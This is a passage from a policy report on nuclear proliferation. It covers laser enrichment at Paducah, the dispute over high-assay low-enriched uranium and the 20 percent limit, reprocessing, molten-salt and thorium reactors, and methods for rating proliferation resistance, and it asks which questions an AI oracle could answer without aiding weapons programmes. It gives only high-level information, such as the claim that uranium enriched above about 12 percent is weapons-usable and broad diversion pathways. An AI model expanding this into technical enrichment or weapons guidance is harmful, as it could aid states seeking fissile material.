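In 2013 the NRC reported that the Wilmington plant would use about as much energy as a centrifuge plant and would be only a third to a half smaller. The site needed nearly 100 acres, and the main building would have covered about 600,000 square feet. The agency expected such plants to leave distinctive traces in the environment and knew of no enrichment technology too small or too efficient to detect.

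Those figures describe a commercial plant. A secret plant could be much smaller, because it would not need to fuel dozens of power stations. Acton pointed out that A. Q. Khan's centrifuge plant in Pakistan was less than a hundredth the size of today's commercial plants. The NRC therefore showed that nobody could hide the plant GLE wanted to build, which hardly anyone had disputed, but it did not rule out hiding a smaller one.

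NTI's comparison has the opposite fault, because it sets a small secret laser plant against commercial centrifuge plants, which cover tens of thousands of square metres. A secret centrifuge plant would also be small. Iran built one inside a mountain at Fordow, and the United States, Britain and France exposed it in 2009. Lasers would therefore worsen an existing problem, but there is too little public evidence to say by how much.

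The difficulty of the technology is a better reason for calm. Snyder notes that long efforts to develop laser enrichment had had limited success. The United States spent years on an earlier method at Livermore and halted the work in 1999. It had also cancelled a laser plant for plutonium that the Department of Energy planned in the 1980s. Even GLE, which had the design and a licence from 2012, did not complete its pilot demonstration until 2025. World Nuclear News' *Laser enrichment technology moves to next level* puts private spending on the project at more than $550 million. Weak demand for uranium explains some of the delay, so a determined government would need less than those 13 years.

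NTI accepts that a secret laser programme would require rare expertise and that many states would struggle to obtain the lasers. Slakey said in 2012 that some of the equipment was easy to buy but only about half a dozen manufacturers worldwide could make certain other components. Exporting governments could watch those few suppliers closely. CSIS considers the technology far out of reach for terrorists and worries instead about technically capable states, such as Iran, that could add it to an existing nuclear programme.

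In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without declaring the work. The case shows, on a small scale, what a capable state can do unnoticed. A laboratory experiment is far from an enrichment plant, but a state that wanted a plant would probably start with a similar experiment.

Some controls would remain effective. A SILEX-type laser plant needs uranium in the same chemical form as a centrifuge plant, so a state would still have to mine or buy uranium and convert it. The IAEA already monitors much of that supply chain. Inspectors could also learn which signs to look for by studying a declared laser plant, but secrecy makes this harder. In 2013 the NRC and the Department of Energy were still examining whether the IAEA could usefully inspect such a plant without learning classified information. NTI suggests requiring states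 to report more of their laser work to the agency.

### One property, two uses

GLE's commercial case and its critics' warning both depend on Silex's claim to investors that its process is far more efficient than centrifuges and may cost less to build and run. If that is true, electricity companies would get cheaper fuel, and a state with a secret programme would need a smaller plant. If Silex is exaggerating, people are overestimating both the benefit and the risk.

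An oracle's answer to a question about cheaper enrichment would have the same two uses. A good answer would contain nothing about weapons, so a reviewer would find no dangerous passage to delete. Checking the user's purpose would not help much either, because anyone who later obtained a copy of the answer could use it just as well.

The licence limits enrichment at Paducah to 8 percent, and inspectors enforce that limit. The NRC acknowledges that an operator could in theory change the equipment at an enrichment plant to exceed its limit, which is one reason it inspects. A foreign government that obtained a description of the process would not be bound by the licence or subject to those inspections.

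Cheaper enrichment does not always make a secret plant easier to build. A fuel company cares about the cost of enrichment at a very large plant, while a secret programme cares about how small a working plant can be. Gaseous-diffusion plants, for example, made fuel for decades but were hard to hide. An oracle could probably help a company plan fuel purchases, finance a plant or prepare a licence application without helping a secret programme. The risk is greatest when its answer is a new separation method that works well on a small scale.

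An oracle could lower the engineering knowledge barrier to SILEX more than any other barrier. Snyder showed how far one researcher could get with published physics. GLE learned the rest from years of testing and keeps it secret, but an oracle might be able to work it out independently.

US law requires anyone in the United States who makes an invention or discovery useful for producing fissile material to report it to the Department of Energy, unless they have applied for a patent. The department then decides what to classify. Lawmakers wrote this rule for human inventors. Someone who received a new enrichment method from an oracle might not know they had to report it, and the oracle might give the same answer to somebody else before the department acted.

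### Fuel without the method

Enrichment companies can already sell a plant without selling the technology. Under a "black box" arrangement, the supplier installs sealed machines that only its own cleared staff may see inside, so the customer gets the enriched uranium without learning how to make the machines.

One commenter on the APS petition argued that laser enrichment is poorly suited to this sealed-equipment arrangement, but the NRC's summary includes no detailed reason. The NRC replied that sealed equipment can add to its rules on classified technology but cannot replace them. Even a perfect seal would protect only the method, and a host government could still seize the plant and try to run it for its own purposes. The arrangement therefore also needs inspectors and, ideally, machines that stop working without the supplier.

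Selling fuel instead of plants keeps the equipment and the method in the supplier's country. The Paducah plant would work this way, since Cameco has agreed to buy all its output and any foreign customer would receive only uranium. The method could still leak, as Dutch centrifuge technology did. Acton said of the planned Wilmington plant that "the challenge is to stop a leakage over the decades", and the Paducah plant may operate for four decades.

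Customers also have to trust the supplier. Americans bought Russian enrichment because it was cheap, and since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the US government has been trying to end that dependence. Other countries can likewise conclude that depending on the United States is risky. Some will want their own plants however good the terms, and a few will use the risk of a cut-off as an excuse to build them. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose supply fails, which weakens that excuse, but the reserve would not sustain a large nuclear industry for long.

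An oracle cannot ship fuel, so its operators could not copy this solution directly. They could instead withhold new enrichment methods from the public and give them only to a government or a cleared company that already protects such secrets. GLE holds SILEX in a similar way, but a written design is much easier to copy than a plant, so Acton's worry about leaks would apply more strongly.

The United States would also lose less by refusing SILEX altogether than it first appears. Slakey's figure suggests that cheaper enrichment would hardly change household bills. Security of supply is the stronger argument for SILEX in 2026, but centrifuges can also provide it, and other countries already know how to build them. The Department of Energy has committed billions of dollars to three other enrichment projects, and the NRC is reviewing a large centrifuge plant in Tennessee. Without lasers, the country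 would mainly lose the uranium in the Paducah stockpile and would have to replace it with mined uranium.

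## Advanced reactor fuel: the dispute over high-assay low-enriched uranium

The licence for the laser plant at Paducah allows enrichment only up to 8 percent uranium-235, but most companies designing new kinds of reactor want fuel much closer to 20 percent. Regulators class uranium below 20 percent as low-enriched because they assume a state would have to enrich it further to make a weapon. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), including Richard Garwin, a designer of the first hydrogen bomb, argued in the journal *Science* that the 20 percent limit is too high. If they are right, reactor companies are about to trade in weapons-usable material under rules written for less dangerous fuel.

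### Why reactor designers want HALEU

A reactor has to keep enough neutrons in its core to sustain the chain reaction. A small core loses a larger share of them through its surface, and extra uranium-235 makes up for the loss. Some proposed microreactors would lose so many neutrons that they would not start on ordinary fuel. Fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons down, also need more highly enriched fuel. For other designs, the reasons for using it are mainly economic. Energy Central's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* mentions higher power levels and longer fuel life.

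Most designers aim for 19.75 percent enrichment because more uranium-235 almost always makes the engineering easier, but much stricter rules begin at 20 percent. The US government defines HALEU as uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, while Kemp and colleagues use the term only for 10 to 20 percent, so their objection does not apply to a reactor that runs on 8 or 9 percent fuel.

### Where the 20 percent line came from

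The line dates from 1954, when the United States was preparing to export research reactors under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Higher enrichment made these reactors more compact and more useful, so officials wanted to allow as much enrichment as they safely could. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran both civilian and military nuclear work, asked the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos for advice.

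*NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*, from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), describes the outcome. The commission's research director reported that uranium enriched to 10 percent was unsuitable for any practical weapon. He recommended exporting nothing enriched above 20 percent and capping the total amount of 10 to 20 percent fuel that any one country could hold. Frank von Hippel, one of Kemp's co-authors, helped found the panel.

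Governments later dropped the cap on quantity but kept the limit on enrichment, though for a time they ignored that too. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used research reactors to win allies and supplied about forty countries with weapons-grade fuel. The 20 percent limit returned for new exports after India's 1974 nuclear test. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States and Russia began converting the old reactors to fuel enriched to 19.75 percent.

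In its domestic security rules, the commission also exempted any quantity of uranium enriched to less than 20 percent from its stricter requirements, and the NRC adopted the same threshold in 1979. Kemp and colleagues suggest that nobody worried about HALEU because research reactors used little of it and officials expected a future of plutonium-fuelled reactors, which would have made its risk seem minor by comparison. The records that would settle the matter are still classified. In 1984 J. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos for decades, told Congress that uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent was usable in weapons.

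### The case for a lower line

Kemp and colleagues made their own estimate using published data and a simple formula from the wartime bomb project. They concluded that uranium enriched to above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon, though a bulkier and more awkward one than designers would choose.

This mattered less when HALEU was a research material. Power reactors would need far more of it, and a single reactor might hold enough for a weapon. When the article appeared, the US government was funding more than ten such designs, Britain had announced a subsidy for HALEU production, and France was looking into it. According to the article, weapons-design software has also spread around the world, so preventing proliferation depends more on controlling the material.

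"The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium" asked Congress to have NNSA commission a new study by experts from the weapons laboratories. Because the Department of Energy both promotes HALEU and oversees those laboratories, the paper also called for an independent body with security clearances to review the study and publish an unclassified summary. On the available evidence, it suggested that an enrichment limit of 10 to 12 percent for power reactors would strike a reasonable balance, and it expected many designs to remain viable under that limit at modest cost.

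The authors wanted companies that kept using more highly enriched fuel to guard it like other weapons-usable material. HALEU is at most a Category II material under US and international standards, which means that security staff must be able to detect a theft early. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium, in large enough quantities, fall under Category I, which requires staff to prevent the theft. The change would require a much larger guard force and stronger buildings, which would probably be a serious burden for a microreactor at a remote mine.

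### The industry's rebuttal

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied in an open letter that September. Its main complaint was that the article ignored safeguards. The society wrote that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert it. That is a good record, but it is weaker evidence about an industry that ships HALEU by the tonne, because research reactors held so little of it, as Kemp and colleagues had already pointed out.

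The society also objected to calling a material weapons-usable merely because it can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It argued that turning HALEU into a working device would be very complex, and impossible with certain fuels. This objection is a stronger answer to fears of terrorism than to concerns about a state with its own fuel industry, which also handles uranium in forms other than finished fuel.

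*Science* had highlighted a line from the article saying that some countries "would be only days away from a bomb". The society called this inflammatory and unsupported, and its objection is persuasive. The article gives no timetable, and the claim could be true only of a state that had already designed and built every other part of a weapon, which took past weapons programmes years.

The society argued that the United States should not redefine weapons-usable uranium on its own, because governments had agreed on the present definitions through the IAEA. It accused Kemp and colleagues of calling for a study while announcing what the study should find. This criticism has some merit, although they had presented their figure as provisional. Both sides also claimed support from the National Academies' *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Technology Options* (2023). Kemp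 and colleagues cited its call for a fresh assessment of HALEU, while the society said that a lower threshold would contradict the report. Both could be right, since asking for an assessment does not commit anyone to a lower limit.

Finally, the society asked why people with security clearances would discuss the claim in public if it were true. Bostrom would call such discussion an attention hazard. But classification had kept outsiders from checking whether the 20 percent rule rested on good physics or on convenience, and Mark had testified openly forty years earlier. If the authors had published only their conclusion, they would have drawn less attention to the subject, but the conclusion would have been harder to believe.

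Even if the society is right about the material itself, a market for HALEU would give more states a civilian reason to enrich uranium to just below 20 percent. Reaching that level takes most of the separation work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. Iran gave a civilian reason in 2010, when it began enriching to nearly 20 percent and said the fuel was for a research reactor in Tehran.

### The promised study and the fuel supply

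The *Science* authors replied to the society in the trade magazine *Nuclear News* in November 2024. In a statement the following January, NNSA (2025) noted that the article, the rebuttal and the reply all recommended that the agency evaluate the risk, and said it was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies. It also listed reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form as important factors, which is closer to the 1954 advice than to a rule based on enrichment alone.

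The administration changed a few weeks later. IPFM reported at the time that the study would probably go ahead, but no published report is known, and it is unclear whether the Academies ever began the study. NNSA described its own earlier evaluations as largely classified, so there may be more work that is not public.

The US government has been building up the supply of HALEU more slowly than the industry hoped. According to *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, the enrichment company Centrus had made about 0.6 tonnes at a demonstration plant in Ohio by June 2025. It was due to make the same amount again by the end of June 2026, and officials told the auditors it was on track. An industry survey in 2021 had estimated that demand would reach 125 tonnes by 2025.

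The Department of Energy expects to have about 21 tonnes of high-assay low-enriched uranium available by the end of 2028, mostly by diluting highly enriched uranium left over from the weapons programme. The official view is that dilution makes bomb material harmless. If Kemp and colleagues are right, the diluted uranium is less useful for a weapon but still usable in one, and it moves from heavily guarded federal sites to commercial ones.

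Fifteen companies asked for a share, and the department made conditional commitments to eight of them in 2025. GAO doubts that the department can meet all their near-term needs. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) describes a further round in July, which added NASA's planned nuclear-powered Mars mission and gave Radiant, a microreactor company, a second allocation for a reactor at a Space Force base in Colorado.

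Commercial supply should follow. In January 2026 the US Department of Energy awarded $900 million each to Centrus and the newer company General Matter to build HALEU capacity. Centrus has agreed to supply HALEU for up to five of the developer Oklo's reactors from 2029 (World Nuclear News, *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment*, 2026). Only Russia and China can now make HALEU at scale, but the European company Urenco expects to produce 10 tonnes a year in Britain from the early 2030s.

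The delay gives regulators some time. Lowering the limit would cost least now, while most of these reactors exist only as designs, and each fuel contract and licence raises the cost.

### Fast reactors and plutonium fuel

HALEU raises questions about fresh fuel. Other advanced designs also change what happens to fuel after use, and therefore how inspectors work. At an ordinary power station, inspectors account for nuclear material mostly by counting. Fuel arrives in numbered assemblies, and inspectors check that the same assemblies enter the reactor, come out again and stay in the storage pool.

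Fast reactors can run on plutonium, and some can convert uranium-238 into more plutonium than they consume. Developers see them as a way to get far more energy from each tonne of uranium and leave less long-lived waste. Critics answer that these benefits require separating plutonium repeatedly, and that decades of trials have not produced cheap electricity. France closed its largest fast reactor, Superphénix, in the 1990s. Japan gave up on its Monju reactor in 2016, after it had run for only a few months in two decades. Russia still operates two fast reactors.

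Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies in a fast reactor as they can in any other, but many designs cool them with liquid sodium, which is opaque. Because inspectors can't see the fuel as they can through water, they depend more on cameras and on instruments that track each fuel movement. Plutonium fuel makes a bigger difference. Unlike fresh uranium fuel for an ordinary reactor, which is of little use to a thief, fresh plutonium fuel contains weapons-usable material and lacks the intense radiation that protects spent fuel. It therefore needs Category I security from the factory to the reactor.

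A fast reactor can run on uranium instead of plutonium. TerraPower, for example, plans to fuel its sodium-cooled Natrium reactor with HALEU. If the operator stores the spent fuel without reprocessing it, the reactor creates no separated plutonium, though its fuel still raises the question about the 20 percent enrichment line.

### Reprocessing and surplus plutonium in the United States

A reprocessing plant turns countable fuel assemblies into liquids and powders, which staff have to weigh, sample and analyse. Each measurement has a margin of error, and at a large plant small errors can add up to a substantial amount of plutonium over a year. The IAEA therefore supplements the figures with cameras, seals and continuous on-site inspection. Such plants are among the most expensive sites it inspects.

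India separated the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from the fuel of a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. President Carter responded in 1977 by indefinitely deferring commercial reprocessing in the United States. President Reagan lifted the ban four years later, but no company has opened a reprocessing plant since, mainly because fresh uranium was cheaper.

The current administration wants to remove it. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) named five states, chosen from 28 applications, that might host sites for enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and waste disposal. Patel's *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (2026) reports that on 3 December the department picked those three states to start drafting host agreements. A month earlier, the department had chosen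 eight projects to share up to $50 million for research on fuel made from transuranic elements, which are heavier than uranium and include plutonium, according to World Nuclear News' *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding* (2026).

Some developers prefer newer processes that leave plutonium mixed with other elements from the spent fuel, arguing that nobody could use the mixture directly in a weapon. In 2009, experts from US national laboratories compared several of these processes with the standard method and found only modestly better protection against weapons use, mostly by small groups. A state that owned the plant could separate the plutonium further.

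The United States already has thousands of warheads, so cheap American reprocessing would not help it acquire any. It would affect other countries, which could copy a working process and better answer American objections. In November 2025 Washington said it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, after decades of resisting the idea.

The government is also looking for a use for old weapons plutonium. It had been diluting its surplus and burying it in New Mexico until an executive order in May 2025 largely stopped the work. According to the Department of Energy (2026), five companies entered negotiations in May 2026 over nearly 20 tonnes of the material: Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. The companies would pay for the processing plants and must submit plans for security and safeguards. The department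 promises continuous monitoring and independent oversight.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, another of Kemp's co-authors, has said he would worry less if he could trust the government to impose the right standards (Wilkins 2025, *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*). No US reactor now runs on mixed plutonium and uranium fuel (Kovac 2026, *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*).

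There is a reasonable case for using the plutonium as reactor fuel instead of burying it. It ends up inside intensely radioactive spent fuel, which is harder to steal than the original stock and less attractive to a weapons designer, whereas burial leaves its composition unchanged. But before then, start-ups would have to transport, store and process weapons-grade material, and some of them have no experience guarding anything like it. The danger is theft, and the main remedy is good physical security.

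### Molten salt and thorium

Most molten-salt reactors dissolve their fuel in hot liquid salt that circulates through the core, though a few designs use the salt only to cool solid fuel. Developers like the low pressure and the possibility of refuelling without a shutdown. They also point out that any plutonium stays dispersed in salt too radioactive to handle.

Liquid fuel has no assemblies to count, so inspectors would have to estimate how much fissile material is in a moving liquid whose composition changes by the hour, using instruments that can survive the heat and radiation. Critics doubt that such measurements can give as much confidence as counting. They worry more about designs that clean the fuel salt continuously, because these put chemical separation equipment inside the power station. A reactor with a sealed vessel and no on-site processing is much easier to monitor.

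China has a small experimental molten-salt reactor in the Gobi Desert. Abilene Christian University and its partner Natura Resources plan to build another in Texas, and they received one of the eight HALEU commitments of 2025.

Some of these projects, including China's, also use thorium, a metal more abundant than uranium. Thorium is not fissile, but in a reactor it turns into uranium-233, which is. Supporters say the fuel makes very little plutonium and the uranium-233 comes with traces of uranium-232, whose decay products emit penetrating radiation. The radiation makes the material easier to detect and harder to handle.

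Critics reply that a state could provide shielding and remote handling, as it already does for reprocessing. The IAEA puts uranium-233 in the same class as plutonium, and the United States used it in a nuclear test in 1955. Designers can dilute uranium-233 with ordinary uranium so that chemical separation alone cannot purify it, but the ordinary uranium then produces plutonium. A thorium reactor also needs another fissile material to start, often HALEU or plutonium. Inspectors have worked mostly with uranium and plutonium, so they would need new methods and reference data for thorium fuel. Thorium fuel changes which material has to be guarded, but the claim that it removes the weapons problem is too strong.

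### Which reactor questions an oracle could answer

Much of what the nuclear industry wants to know has little to do with obtaining fissile material. An oracle could work out how a core would behave if its pumps failed, how fast a steel vessel ages, or which safety tests a regulator could drop without losing information. Licensing takes years partly because companies lack good answers to these questions. The answers would also help a government with a secret reactor a little, but states have built adequate production reactors without them since the 1940s.

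Better designs for ordinary fuel could strengthen the material barrier. If an oracle found a compact reactor that performed well below 10 percent enrichment, its buyers would have no reason to want HALEU, and a state that asked for 19.75 percent fuel would find it harder to justify the request. This may not work for the smallest microreactors, which need the extra uranium-235 to run at all.

Sealed cores are harder to judge. The supplier delivers a fuelled reactor and takes it back years later, so the host country never handles fuel and inspectors mainly have to check a seal. However, a small, long-lived core usually needs HALEU or plutonium, and a government that broke the seal would acquire the whole load at once. Everyone would know, which is better than slow, secret diversion. An oracle could add the least risk by designing sealed cores with the lowest workable enrichment, even if they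 need replacing sooner.

Answers about cheaper reprocessing, faster breeding of plutonium or easier production of HALEU make it easier to obtain material for a weapon. As with laser enrichment, the chemistry or engineering would work in a hidden plant as well as in a declared one. A government deciding whether to recycle spent fuel could still learn a lot from an oracle about costs, waste volumes and uranium prices without being given a new separation process.

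Regulators might also want to ask an oracle the question that Los Alamos answered in 1954. They need to know where to set the limit, and they could use that number without seeing the calculations, which would be much closer to weapon design. Affected companies and foreign governments would have to trust the number, as they have had to trust the 20 percent line. Reviewers with clearances could check the oracle's calculations in private and publish only the limit, much as Kemp and colleagues wanted outside experts to do with the weapons laboratories' work.

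## Measuring proliferation resistance: the example sodium fast reactor

The disputes over HALEU and reprocessing depend on which fuel or plant would bring a state closer to a weapon. Engineers have looked for ways to measure the difference since the 1970s. They call what they are measuring proliferation resistance, the degree to which the features of a nuclear energy system hinder a state from using it for weapons. Some of these features are part of the plant, such as the composition of the fuel and the layout of the buildings, and others are institutional, such as treaties and inspections.

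One of the more developed methods comes from the Generation IV International Forum, through which governments share research on six types of advanced reactor. The forum convened a working group in December 2002. An early paper from the project, *Development of a Methodology to Assess Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection*, promised an "objective" comparison between nuclear systems. The group issued a full version of the method in 2006, tried it on an imaginary plant in 2007 and 2008, and published a revision in 2011 as *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection*.

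### From threat to rating

The group called its fictional site the Example Sodium Fast Reactor. *Applying the PR&PP Methodology for a Qualitative Assessment of A Misuse Scenario*, a paper in the European Commission's research archive, describes four medium-sized reactors on one site, with dry storage for fuel and a plant that reprocesses spent fuel into new fuel. The basic version takes in spent fuel from ordinary power stations and consumes the plutonium and other heavy elements in it. Because the site was fictional, the group could test the method without publishing a real site's weak points.

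Analysts first define the threat by specifying who the actor is, what it can do, what it wants and what strategy it would follow. The case study covered three threats from the state that hosts the plant. In concealed diversion, the state secretly removes material it has declared to inspectors. In concealed misuse, it secretly uses a declared plant to make material it has not declared. In breakout, it openly abandons its commitments. The study also covered theft by outsiders, which the method treats separately under physical protection. The full method includes one more threat, in which a state copies the plant's technology at a hidden site.

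The analysts then divide the site into parts, such as a reactor, a store or a transport route, and look in each part for targets, which are material or equipment the actor could use. They build pathways around each target. A complete pathway runs from acquiring material, through processing it, to making a weapon. Early in a design, few details exist, so analysts describe pathways only in broad classes.

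They rate each pathway on six measures:

| Measure | What analysts estimate |
|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | The skill and handling ability the pathway demands |
| Cost | The money and staff it would take |
| Time | The shortest time in which the state could finish |
| Fissile material type | How useful the resulting material would be in a weapon |
| Detection probability | The chance that somebody notices |
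| Detection resource efficiency | How much inspection the plant needs for the energy it produces |

Ratings usually run from very low to very high, though analysts can use numbers where they have them. For example, the cumulative probability of detection increases with each step in a pathway. If a pathway has three steps and inspectors have an independent 30 percent chance of noticing each one, their chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. Analysts have to justify both the 30 percent and the assumption of independence, and for an unbuilt plant both are largely opinion.

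The last measure, inspection efficiency, is the most awkward. A pebble-bed reactor looks inefficient to inspect because it holds its fuel in a great many small balls that inspectors have to count. The Generation IV International Forum concedes that the same feature may be one reason the design resists proliferation.

Finally, the analysts compare pathways on each of the six measures separately, because combining the ratings into a single score would require knowing how much a state cares about, for example, speed compared with secrecy. If one pathway is worse for the state than another on every measure, analysts can rank it lower. Otherwise they report the trade-off. They also keep the results for each threat separate. A state that breaks out openly has less reason to fear detection and may hurry or change its target, so a rating for secret diversion cannot be used for breakout.

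### What the case study found

The working group also defined variations on the plant to test whether the method could be used to distinguish similar designs. The variations included one that consumed heavy elements more thoroughly, one that made as much fuel as it used, and a breeder that made more fuel than it used. The European paper compared two of them with the basic version for the misuse threat.

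The lessons the group drew in 2011 are mostly about the method, with little about which reactor is best. The group found that even a qualitative analysis was useful at the preliminary design stage, and that every evaluation should start with one. Analysts needed access to design experts and safeguards experts. The group also asked for more detailed guidance and greater standardisation, which suggests that two competent teams might have rated the same plant differently.

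A less expected lesson was that the analysts' assumptions could become requirements for the detailed design. Analysts kept having to assume details that the designers hadn't settled, such as how long a door would delay an intruder. If the group wrote these assumptions down, engineers would have to provide a door at least that good or redo the evaluation. *Implications for advanced safeguards derived from PR&PP case study results*, a paper from Los Alamos, reports that the exercise had a similar benefit for inspection, showing how safeguards would work at a site that combines several fuel facilities.

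The case study could show that the method was usable, but not that the ratings were right. No state has ever tried to divert material from the Example Sodium Fast Reactor, and there are too few documented attempts at real plants to check the ratings against.

### Checklists and scores

The IAEA has its own method, developed by its International Project on Innovative Nuclear Reactors and Fuel Cycles (INPRO), which began in 2001. The method checks a nuclear energy system against five requirements, which follow from the basic principle that the system should remain an unattractive way to get material for a weapon. The requirements cover the state's treaty commitments, the attractiveness of its plants and material, ease of inspection, the use of several overlapping protections, and whether designers considered all this early enough. Each requirement has criteria, each with a limit that the system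 must meet.

*Updating and Enhancing the INPRO Proliferation Resistance Methodology for Better Sustainability Assessments* (Scherer, Ardhammar and colleagues, 2023) describes a revision that cut the criteria from 17 to 11. The assessor mainly produces a list of unmet criteria, which the designer or the government can fix. A country with attractive material has to explain why it chose that technology and add protections to match, but it does not fail for having the material. The method covers only plants and material that a state has declared, so unlike the forum's method, it leaves out hidden copies of those plants.

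INPRO avoids weights, but its limits still require judgement. One depends on whether the IAEA can readily achieve its technical objectives at the plant, and two experts could easily disagree about what counts as "readily". The consultants who worked on the 2008 version could not agree on some of the scales and limits, according to the National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013), a review that the US Department of Energy and NNSA requested.

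Attribute scoring comes closest to reducing proliferation resistance to a single number. A US task force set out the approach in 2001. Analysts list the steps of a fuel cycle, from enrichment to waste disposal, and score each step on attributes such as the radiation around the material, its bulk, and how easy it is to get into the building. They can then add up the weighted scores. Texas A&M University developed a later version that combines 14 attributes, using weights supplied by experts, into a figure between 0 (completely vulnerable) and 1 (fully proliferation-proof).

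### How a change in weights reverses a ranking

Suppose analysts score two designs, A and B, from 0 to 10 on three attributes, with higher scores meaning more resistance. Design A is hard to misuse but also hard for inspectors to monitor, while design B is easy to monitor but simpler to misuse. The numbers here are invented.

| Attribute | Design A | Design B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
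| Technical difficulty | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Time | 6 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of detection | 3 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With the first weights, A scores (0.5 × 8) + (0.2 × 6) + (0.3 × 3) = 6.1, and B scores 5.4. With the second weights, A scores 5.1 and B scores 6.2. The ranking reverses even though neither the designs nor the information about them has changed. If the weight on time stays at 0.2, the two designs tie when technical difficulty has a weight of about 0.42, so an expert who preferred 0.45 and one who preferred 0.40 would recommend different reactors.

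The first set of weights is reasonable for assessing breakout, because a state that acts openly isn't trying to avoid detection. The second is reasonable for assessing secret diversion. Small errors in the scores can also change the ranking. If the analysts rated A one point too high on all three attributes, its true total under the first weights would be 5.1, below B's 5.4.

The forum's method of comparing pathways would not rank these two designs, because each is better than the other on at least one attribute. It could rank below A a third design that scored 7, 5 and 2, because A is better on every attribute. Analysts who don't use weights can rank fewer designs, but their rankings don't depend on a guess about what a government wants.

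A weighted average can also hide a single weak step. High scores for fuel storage and waste disposal can offset a low score for a poorly monitored reprocessing line, even though a state seeking material needs only one good pathway. The forum's method is closer to the real problem because it is designed to identify the pathways a state would be most likely to choose.

### Judgement, intentions and politics

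The National Research Council committee examined six methods, including the forum's and Texas A&M's, and found that all of them rely on experts for their data. Adding up scores can make expert opinion look like the output of an objective model. Even measures that sound physical can rest on opinion. For example, some methods treat material as self-protecting once its radiation passes a threshold, but experts have proposed thresholds that differ by a factor of five. Most of the methods did not include an estimate of how uncertainty in the experts' scores would affect the final result, and only the French and Japanese methods came with tests of how much the result changed when analysts varied some of the inputs.

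The forum had already acknowledged part of this in its 2011 revision, warning that informal consultation often gives biased answers because experts ignore uncertainty or follow their colleagues. It recommended a formal process in which four to six experts fill in a questionnaire, comment on drafts, and meet to settle their differences. The committee thought this insufficient because it prefers experts to explain and defend their estimates in front of one another. That criticism is a little harsh, since the forum's process does end in a discussion, but by then the experts have already committed to their answers in writing.

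More fundamentally, none of the six methods assesses a particular state's intent. The committee distinguishes proliferation resistance from proliferation risk, which some analysts define by the likelihood that a state will try a given pathway, its chance of success, and the consequences. Resistance mainly affects the chance of success. A design that halved that chance would not reduce the risk if selling it made the buyer twice as likely to try. The Texas A&M method sets the state's intent to the maximum, and the forum leaves estimates of likelihood to national threat agencies.

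Leaving intentions out makes sense because a reactor may run for forty years or more, and governments change much faster. Iran's nuclear programme, for example, began with American help under the Shah. The committee also found no model of a state's motives that was proven in practice, so adding one would probably have made the scores look more complete without making them more accurate.

Two studies in the late 1970s, one run by the IAEA and one by the US government, concluded that no technical arrangement would be immune to a state determined to acquire weapons. The 2013 committee agreed, writing that "there is no proliferation-proof fuel cycle". It added that policymakers had learned little from the methods beyond what they already knew, such as that enrichment and reprocessing are the most vulnerable steps.

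Officials have seldom used these methods. When the committee asked for examples of one influencing a US decision, NNSA gave two, both using the forum's method. One was a 2008 comparison of fuel cycles with and without recycling, which found that each had different risks and benefits but did not identify a preferred option. The Department of Energy still named recycling as its preferred option in a draft environmental study from the same period.

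The other example concerned pyroprocessing, a dry, high-temperature form of reprocessing. South Korea wanted to use it on fuel of US origin, and the US government had at first decided that it did not count as reprocessing. A later analysis found a negligible difference in proliferation resistance between pyroprocessing and the standard method, and the US government used that finding to help argue for a stricter policy. South Korea disputed the change. The episode shows that an assessment can matter in a negotiation, but not whether American officials would have changed their minds without it.

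Some officials told the committee that they did not want a single combined score, or feared that a framework would replace their own judgement. They preferred to assemble experts for each case and work through a short list of questions. NNSA's export reviewers, for instance, answer the same seven questions about every application. The committee advised against a new or larger research programme on the scoring methods, and suggested that officials agree on a few broad questions about each proposed fuel cycle and compare the answers with those for ordinary reactors whose fuel is used once and then stored.

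### Helping designers early

These criticisms apply mostly to using ratings to choose between fuel cycles. The methods have a better record as a design aid. "Safeguards by design" means planning for inspection while engineers can still move walls and pipes cheaply. According to the Generation IV International Forum, designers directly influence three of the six measures: the type of material, the probability of detection and the effort inspection takes.

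Sodium is opaque whatever scoring method is used, but a designer can reduce the number of openings through which fuel enters and leaves the reactor, so that inspectors have fewer places to watch. Scherer and colleagues report that INPRO's revised manual requires designers to consider proliferation resistance in every design phase, because protections work better and cost less when they are introduced early. An engineer can act on an unmet criterion without agreeing with others on how to weight the criteria.

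Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory (NNL, 2019) also argues that such assessments make the choice between systems more transparent and consistent. This modest claim is fair, because a published table of ratings at least gives critics something specific to dispute, unlike the seven-page unpublished review of laser enrichment.

### AI tools for assessment

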